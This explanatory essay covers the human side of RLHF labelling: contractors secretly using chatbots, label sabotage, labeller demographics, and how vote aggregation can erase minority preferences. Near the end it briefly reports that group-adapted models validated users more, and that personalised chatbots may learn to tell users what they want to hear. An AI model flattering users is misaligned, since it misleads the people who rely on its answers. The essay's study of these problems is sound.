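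A contractor who admitted using AI showed Cox a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The contractor had felt no joy in the job and "just needed a little boost". Pressure may be another reason labellers use AI. The retail expert in Dzieza's article turned to chatbots after the time limit fell to three and a half hours. She asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a prompt so that they would fail it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the new prompt sounded like AI, and had it rewrite the prompt if it did.

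Some contractors review other people's work and look for AI use. Their instructions forbid GPTZero and all other detectors because such tools "are not reliable". Instead, the reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots (such as too many dashes) and tasks finished very quickly. They are told to judge the overall pattern and not rely on one clue. They must not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and AI translation.

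Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. Those tools could be monitoring software, so Mercor's statement is compatible with a ban on text detectors.

### The risk of accusing honest labellers

The clues reviewers look for also appear in honest work. Some people like dashes, and an expert may finish quickly because the question is easy. One contractor says that when reviewers post examples in a chat channel and ask "Is this AI?", colleagues usually say yes, but their opinions can't establish who wrote the text.

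Even a fairly accurate reviewer will accuse many innocent people if most labellers are honest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labellers use AI, and a reviewer flags 80 of them and 5% of the other 900. The reviewer accuses 125 people, of whom 45, or 36%, are innocent. If the project acts only when a second reviewer with the same error rates independently agrees, it accuses about 66 people, of whom two are innocent. But if both reviewers believe that dashes are a sign of AI, they will tend to accuse the same honest people, and the second opinion will help much less.

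The instructions also forbid reviewers to tell labellers why they suspect AI use, because knowing the reasons would help people hide it. The retail expert's rewriting shows that this concern is real, but labellers who don't know the evidence against them can't explain it. Mercor promises immediate removal once AI use is confirmed, and its statement mentions no appeal.

A fairer process could keep the reviewers' general methods secret while letting the labeller respond. The project could ask the labeller to explain the reasoning behind a disputed answer, or to do a similar task on a video call. Someone who wrote a detailed critique of a tax calculation should be able to discuss it. Keystroke records can also help, because drafts and corrections typed over half an hour are evidence of honest work, although a labeller could still copy from another screen. Until the project decides, it can leave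 the disputed work out of training and pay for it as usual.

Comparisons are harder to investigate than written answers because a choice between two answers leaves no text to examine. Asking labellers to write a short reason for each choice would provide some text, but a chatbot can write that too.

### Random and hostile labels

Some labellers do poor work on purpose. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or deliberately pick the worst output. The contractor had felt guilty about doing this kind of work, and doubted that the sabotage mattered much when hundreds of others were also rating.

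The average effect is easy to calculate. If a share f of labels is bad, the accuracy of the whole set is

(1 − f) × p + f × q

where p is the accuracy of ordinary labels and q that of the bad ones. Under favourable assumptions, InstructGPT's agreement rate implied that a single label was right about 84% of the time. A guess is right 50% of the time. A saboteur who judges as well as everyone else and then picks the other answer is right 16% of the time. The last column uses the earlier rough formula, n(2p − 1)², to estimate how many labels would teach a reward model as much as 1,000 ordinary ones.

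| What happens to 10% of the labels | Accuracy of all labels | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.0% | 1,000 |
| Labellers guess | 80.6% | 1,230 |
| Labellers reverse their choices | 77.2% | 1,560 |

Ten per cent of a pool of 40 would be four people. The contractor's doubts are reasonable for one person among several hundred, as long as that person's labels are spread across all kinds of prompt. If one labeller in 300 reversed every choice, accuracy would fall only from 84% to about 83.8%.

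Average label accuracy does not show the damage when bad labels are concentrated on one subject. Suppose a project has 10,000 comparisons, 300 of them about medicines, and collects one label for each. If a saboteur reverses 300 labels at random, accuracy falls to 82% on every subject. The typical gap between the scores of the better and worse answers narrows from about 1.66 to 1.51, so the reward model still scores the better answer higher.

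If the same person is the project's only pharmacist and reverses all 300 medical labels, overall accuracy is again 82%, but accuracy on the medical labels is 16% and the gap becomes −1.66. Unless the model has learned enough from other subjects to compensate, it will give higher scores to the worse medical answers. This is a particular danger in projects that rely on a few specialists, since nobody else may be qualified to notice the errors.

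Secret AI use may not lower average accuracy. If human labellers are right 84% of the time, and a tenth of the labels come from a chatbot that is also right 84% of the time, overall accuracy stays the same. But the chatbot may repeat the same mistake on a certain kind of question, such as always preferring the longer answer to questions about contracts. Labellers who consult the same chatbot will also agree more often, so the agreement rate may rise while the data gets worse.

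A random check of 100 labels from the project with the saboteur would include only about three on medicines. Checking a minimum number of labels for each subject and each labeller would be much more likely to expose the sabotage. A second pharmacist would have to review the medical labels.

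## Who the labellers are and whether it changes the model

Even honest and attentive labellers may judge the same answer differently depending on where they live or what they believe. Most preference datasets contain little information about the people who labelled them, as Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) point out in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. OpenAI's early projects are partial exceptions because the researchers surveyed their labellers.

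Nineteen InstructGPT labellers replied to OpenAI's survey. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. In the earlier Reddit summary project, 21 labellers replied, of whom 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

These percentages describe very few people. The InstructGPT nationality figures are consistent with 18 answers, so 22% means four people. In a pool of 40, the true Filipino share could have been anywhere from 10%, if none of the 22 people who didn't answer were Filipino, to 65%, if all of them were. The survey doesn't establish that most of the pool was under 35, because only 14 of the 40 are known to have been. It also counted people rather than labels, so someone who ranked thousands of answers counted the same as someone who ranked a hundred.

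Surveys like InstructGPT's can show that a pool of labellers included certain people, but they are poor evidence of proportions. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) describes OpenAI's annotators as mostly Filipino and Bangladeshi, "50% of all crowd workers". That figure probably comes from the InstructGPT survey, in which eight of 18 people were from those two countries.

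A pool's make-up affects the data if the people who take the work also label differently from those who don't. Survey researchers call this selection bias. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, give the example of a cyclist annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes. The cyclist may be keener than others to label photos of possible violations, and quicker to see a violation in them. Similarly, if the people who accept work on offensive text mind it least, a model trained on their labels will be too tolerant of it.

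### How far groups differ

To compare groups fairly, a study needs people from each group to judge the same items. For the *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) at Google had 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They removed 19 of the judges for careless work, leaving 104. Each judge answered 16 safety questions per conversation, and the researchers counted a judge as finding a conversation unsafe if any answer was yes.

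About a third of the ratings were "unsafe". Latine participants agreed with one another significantly more than members of other ethnic groups did. Aroyo and colleagues concluded that some demographic traits influence safety judgements more than others.

The choice between experts and the public had a large effect on the labels. A safety expert's label differed from the majority's on 34% of the conversations, and in most of those cases the expert considered the conversation unsafe while the majority considered it safe. The voting rule may explain part of this, because the majority label is still "safe" when 40 of 104 people object to a conversation.

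Differences between ethnic groups can be modest on average. In Pei and Jurgens' study of Reddit comments, where typical offensiveness ratings were around 2, Black participants rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than white participants did. Women's and men's ratings differed by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance.

Labellers' demographic group can have a large effect on their labels even when differences between items have a much larger one. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined labels for sexism in tweets and found that the odds of a Black labeller calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a white labeller. But differences between tweets accounted for about 92% of the variation in labels, leaving about 8% for demographic traits and all other factors.

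Both results can be true because group differences matter most on borderline tweets. If a white labeller has a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, multiplying the odds by 5.5 raises the chance to 85%. If the chance is already 99%, it rises only to 99.8%. A dataset full of obvious cases will therefore make the labellers' backgrounds seem unimportant, even if those backgrounds affect many of the labels on borderline tweets.

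People within a group also differ. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men tended to rate the same answers as less toxic than women did, and conservatives tended to rate them as more emotionally aware than liberals did. But agreement on toxicity within each gender, political or ethnic group was low (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44), so it is hard to predict how someone will rate a particular answer just from knowing that they are, for example, conservative.

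Knowing who is rating may help a model predict ratings more than knowing the rater's demographic traits. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports that adding demographic information improved predictions of individual ratings by about 10%. It compares this result with an earlier model by Gordon and colleagues, whose average error fell from 0.81 to 0.61 when it had each rater's identity as well as their demographic traits. Adding identities did not improve the newer paper's own model (the error was 0.80 with them and 0.77 without). The results suggest that personal habits can matter more than group membership, but that models don't always learn them.

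PRISM extends the comparison beyond the United States. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. Participants chose their own topics, and their backgrounds somewhat influenced what they chose. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people in any other region. Of the links tested between identity and topic, 11% were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance.

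People from different regions also ranked the models differently. One Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. But the rankings also varied considerably between random samples of 100 people, so some of these differences may be noise. Even when participants asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, they preferred different answers.

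### Labellers can choose only from what they see

A varied pool of labellers is of little use if all the candidate answers reflect the same values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, a religious labeller has to pick one, and the data will record a preference for a secular answer.

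To find out how common this problem is, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected some of the answers to express opposing values, such as traditional or religious values versus secular ones, and economic and physical security versus personal freedom.

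People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and nearly all of the English answers leaned towards secular values and personal freedom. By the researchers' measure, these answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. A language model classified the models' answers, and it was 80 to 91% accurate on answers whose values the researchers had labelled. Because the researchers deliberately offered people answers with contrasting values, the survey shows what people choose from such a range, not how often they would ask for it.

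The models could express other values if asked. When Zhang and colleagues told one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. The researchers then trained models to favour particular values, using either ordinary candidate answers or deliberately varied ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers had little effect, even when they came from 21 different models. After fine-tuning on varied answers, the new model expressed the intended value better than the original in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons. These experiments show that the choice of answers limits what training can teach, but they don't test this with human labels, because a language model acted as the labeller.

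The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on them. A project with a small budget could use the same one-line instruction before paying for a more varied pool of labellers.

### Whether the differences reach the model

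Ali and colleagues tested whether the choice of labellers changes the model by training separate models on ratings from different groups. They compared the groups in pairs, using the same number of ratings from each group in a pair, and repeated the experiment with seven models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They then used GPT-4o-mini to score the trained models' answers.

| Groups whose ratings trained the models | What GPT-4o-mini scored | Difference |
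|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals compared with conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White compared with Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant, so the labellers' identities affected the models, but the effects were small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, about seven times the difference between models trained on women's and men's ratings.

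Conservative and Black participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. This doesn't show that white or liberal labellers produce better models. The scores may be lower because generous raters accept more answers as good examples, so the model learns a less demanding standard. Or GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness may be closer to that of the white and liberal participants. The researchers found that it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but this doesn't show whether the experts' standard suited every group.

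Other studies start with finished models and look for groups with similar opinions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score the possible answers to questions from American opinion surveys. Elle turned the scores into shares with the formula

share of answer i = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + …)

where r_i is the score of answer i. If a model gives "agree" a score of 1 and "disagree" a score of 0, the shares are 73% and 27%. Elle then compared these with the shares of real people who gave each answer, using a scale on which 1 is a perfect match.

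The match depended more on the reward model than on the group. When Elle repeated the comparison with PRISM's participants, the match with the whole group ranged from 0.73 for one reward model to 0.93 for another. But the order of the groups, from best match to worst, tended to be similar across models, and on the American surveys the closest match was with Southerners with less formal education.

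This pattern can't simply be traced to the labellers. A reward model that scores all the answers similarly will give them nearly equal shares, so it will seem close to any group that is evenly divided. Some of the ranking may therefore reflect how much each group's members agree, rather than whose views the model learned. Elle also didn't compare the models with the people who had labelled their training data.

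Some of a model's leanings may come from its pretraining text, before any labeller is involved. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares a model before and after preference training and concludes that the training is shallow and leaves the original model's partisan structure intact. Measuring labellers' influence therefore requires testing the model before preference training as well as after.

Chatbots' overuse of words such as "delve" might be another effect of labellers' tastes. If labellers treat certain words as a sign of good writing, a reward model could learn to favour them. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) reports that tests on Llama models are consistent with RLHF contributing to the overuse of particular words. But people judging texts seemed to treat "delve" differently from other overused words, perhaps because they associated it with chatbots. Experiments run now may therefore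 not reproduce what labellers preferred before ChatGPT was well known.

Even if RLHF is responsible, this evidence doesn't show that labellers from a particular country taught models to write this way. To test that, researchers could show people in several countries pairs of passages that differ only in one word. If labellers in one country chose the passage with "delve" more often than typical users elsewhere, their taste could explain part of the overuse.

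### Whether one pool's model suits other people

OpenAI's two early tests of this were encouraging. Ouyang and colleagues found that outside labellers also preferred InstructGPT. They also found that reward models trained on four of five groups of labellers predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for their training groups. Guessing would be right half the time, so the models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing when predicting new labellers' choices.

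These are weak tests of how well a model would suit the wider public, because the old and new labellers all came from the same vendors and so had probably sought similar work and accepted similar conditions. If people who take such jobs are unusually tolerant of crude jokes, both groups will be.

Average accuracy over all prompts can also hide serious disagreements. Only 1.1% of the reward model's training prompts asked for a moral judgement, and 7.7% asked for opinionated content. Suppose people in another country share the labellers' preferences on 95% of prompts but always prefer the opposite answer on the other 5%. If the reward model predicts the labellers' preferences equally well on both kinds of prompt, its accuracy falls only from 72.4% for the labellers to 70.2% for the other country. This drop is smaller than the one between OpenAI's own groups, even though the model would usually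 be wrong about the other country's preferences on the prompts where the two disagree.

A stronger test would leave out all labellers from one country or vendor during training. It would also report accuracy separately for prompts on topics such as religion and politics. Ouyang and colleagues say that broader groups, and prompts on which people disagree, need more study.

In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues let a random group of participants choose their favourite of 21 models, then measured how much other people liked the winner. Groups of ten were more likely to choose an unpopular model than groups of 100. In the American data, the choice tended to be worse for the public when only men made it than when a representative sample did.

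The average result for the whole population seemed slightly better when 100 white Americans chose than when a representative sample of 100 Americans did, but people who weren't white were worse off. A project that checks only average satisfaction could therefore count a change as an improvement even if it left a minority less satisfied.

Americans picked even the most popular model at most 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others chosen at random. This suggests that even a perfectly representative group can't find a single model that most people prefer. But the participants were choosing between finished models, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if each group had trained its own.

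### How a 70/30 split disappears

Suppose many users tell a chatbot about a bereavement. For each message, labellers choose between a secular reply and a religious one, and 70% of the public would prefer the secular reply. If a project takes the majority's choice, the result depends on how many labellers judge each message.

| Labellers per message | Messages on which the secular reply wins | Score gap the reward model learns |
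|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 78% | 1.29 |
| 9 | 90% | 2.21 |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | Grows without limit |

More labellers reduce random errors, but here they also remove the minority's preference from the data. With nine labellers and a majority vote, the reward model learns from data in which the public appears to be split 90 to 10. If the project keeps every vote as a separate comparison, the gap stays at 0.85 however many people it asks.

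Keeping every vote is not enough to preserve the split in the chatbot's answers, because reinforcement learning favours whichever answer scores higher. If training ran until it reached the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the odds of a secular reply would be

starting odds × e^(gap / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If both replies start out equally likely and β is 1, the final odds are e^0.85, or about 70 to 30. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02, for which the formula gives odds of more than a billion billion to one. Real training stops long before that, but it pushes in the same direction. A project that wants to serve both groups needs another way to do so, such as training the chatbot to ask whether the user would find religious comfort helpful.

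Ali and colleagues compared several ways of handling disagreement in a real dataset. They trained models on toxicity ratings combined in different ways and measured how much the toxicity of the models' answers fell.

| How the researchers handled ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Took the average | −0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Used only the first person's rating | −0.146 |
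| Kept only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority rating. Using only unanimous ratings may have done poorly partly because it left too little data, since people disagreed on 85% of the answers. But averaging also produced one rating per answer and did almost as well as keeping every rating. This suggests that much of the benefit came from recording how toxic people found an answer, which a majority vote can discard. The drop in toxicity doesn't show that the models represented minority views better.

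A majority vote can still be a reasonable way to settle a dispute if labellers have authority as representatives of the public. Coyne notes that a minority has more reason to accept the result when there are many votes and it can expect to win some of them. That condition fails if the same 30% lose every vote about religion.

### Options for a more representative model

A project that wants to know what the public thinks can recruit a representative sample, which can be fairly cheap if each person does little work. PRISM paid £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, which comes to roughly £16,000 for 1,500 people before fees. But an hour leaves little time for training, so the method suits questions of taste better than detailed rules. Eckman and colleagues point out that many people have no interest in labelling data. Those who volunteer may differ from those who don't. Small groups are also easy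 to outvote even in a perfect sample, because a group that makes up 2% of the population will have only about 20 members in a sample of 1,000.

Quotas can ensure that a project recruits enough people from small demographic groups. For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. Quotas make recruitment slower, and researchers have to decide which traits to balance. A pool balanced by age and ethnicity may still contain hardly any religious people, and 13 multiracial participants can't represent everyone who identifies as multiracial.

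The law may also rule out quotas, as it did for InstructGPT. Academic studies recruit participants this way, but a company may not be allowed to when hiring workers, so it should take legal advice in each country. It may instead be able to recruit widely, ask people to volunteer their personal details, and balance the data afterwards. Meta's researchers built balanced subsets of Community Alignment that include 2,215 of its 3,603 labellers. A project that uses only the balanced part still pays for the labels it leaves out.

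Weighting keeps all the labels but counts some more than others. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. Suppose four of 40 labellers belong to the group, and the project wants their views to count for half of the total. Each of them then needs nine times the weight of anyone else. A standard formula from survey research estimates how many equally weighted people would give an equally precise result:

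effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here it gives 72² / 360, or about 14. The project has paid 40 people but gets the precision of about 14, and half of the result depends on four people who may not agree with each other. The project also has to decide which groups a text affects. For a joke about a religion, these might include its followers, its former members and people living under its laws. Some crowd workers give false answers about themselves to protect their privacy, so the weights may be wrong.

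Keeping disagreement in the data avoids declaring one group right. A project can store every vote with an anonymous identifier for each labeller, which costs little if it already collects several labels per item. Starting to collect several labels for every item is much more expensive, so most projects would do so only for contested subjects. The main difficulty is that some disagreement comes from carelessness or confusion, so the project still needs attention checks and a sample of repeated items.

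Ouyang and colleagues also suggest training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups. Each group's version needs its own data, so dividing a budget evenly among ten groups leaves each with a tenth of the labels. Users could choose the version they liked, but its answers might still affect other people, such as the target of a hostile message. Agreement within groups is also low, so a model trained for "conservatives" would often misjudge a particular conservative.

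Training for one group may also change how much a model flatters people. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) tested versions of four models adapted to different groups. With DPO, the Democrat version of each model scored higher than the Republican version on a measure of validating the user, by 0.12 to 0.36 points. A company offering such versions would need to check them for flattery as well as for whether they express the right opinions.

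Training a model on each person's preferences avoids treating a group as if all its members agreed. Community Alignment is useful for studying this approach because half of its labellers completed at least 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. But a chatbot that learns each user's tastes may also learn to tell them what they want to hear.

### Asking the public

Recent projects have asked many more people than OpenAI's early ones did. In 2025, Meta published a survey of 15,000 people about how chatbots should answer. An outside advisory group reviewed the project's plans. Meta also paid the labellers of the Community Alignment dataset between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, and released the dataset for others to use. Ali and colleagues told the participants in their study, published the same year, that their ratings would help to train future language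 models.

Projects of this kind collect evidence about public opinion but don't give the public control. Meta's researchers offer their data for research and say they don't advocate releasing models that maximise any one of the values they studied. The participants would have authority in Coyne's sense only if the company agreed in advance to follow their decisions.

Kirk and colleagues make a similar point about their own project, writing that effective participation "requires being asked and being heard". They add that the people whose feedback makes RLHF work don't usually share in the profits. A company that consults the public could at least publish the questions, the results and the changes it made to the model, so participants can see whether their answers had an effect. It should also report where it rejected the majority's view and why. Some majority preferences may be unsafe to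 follow, and people may want things from a chatbot that turn out to be bad for them.
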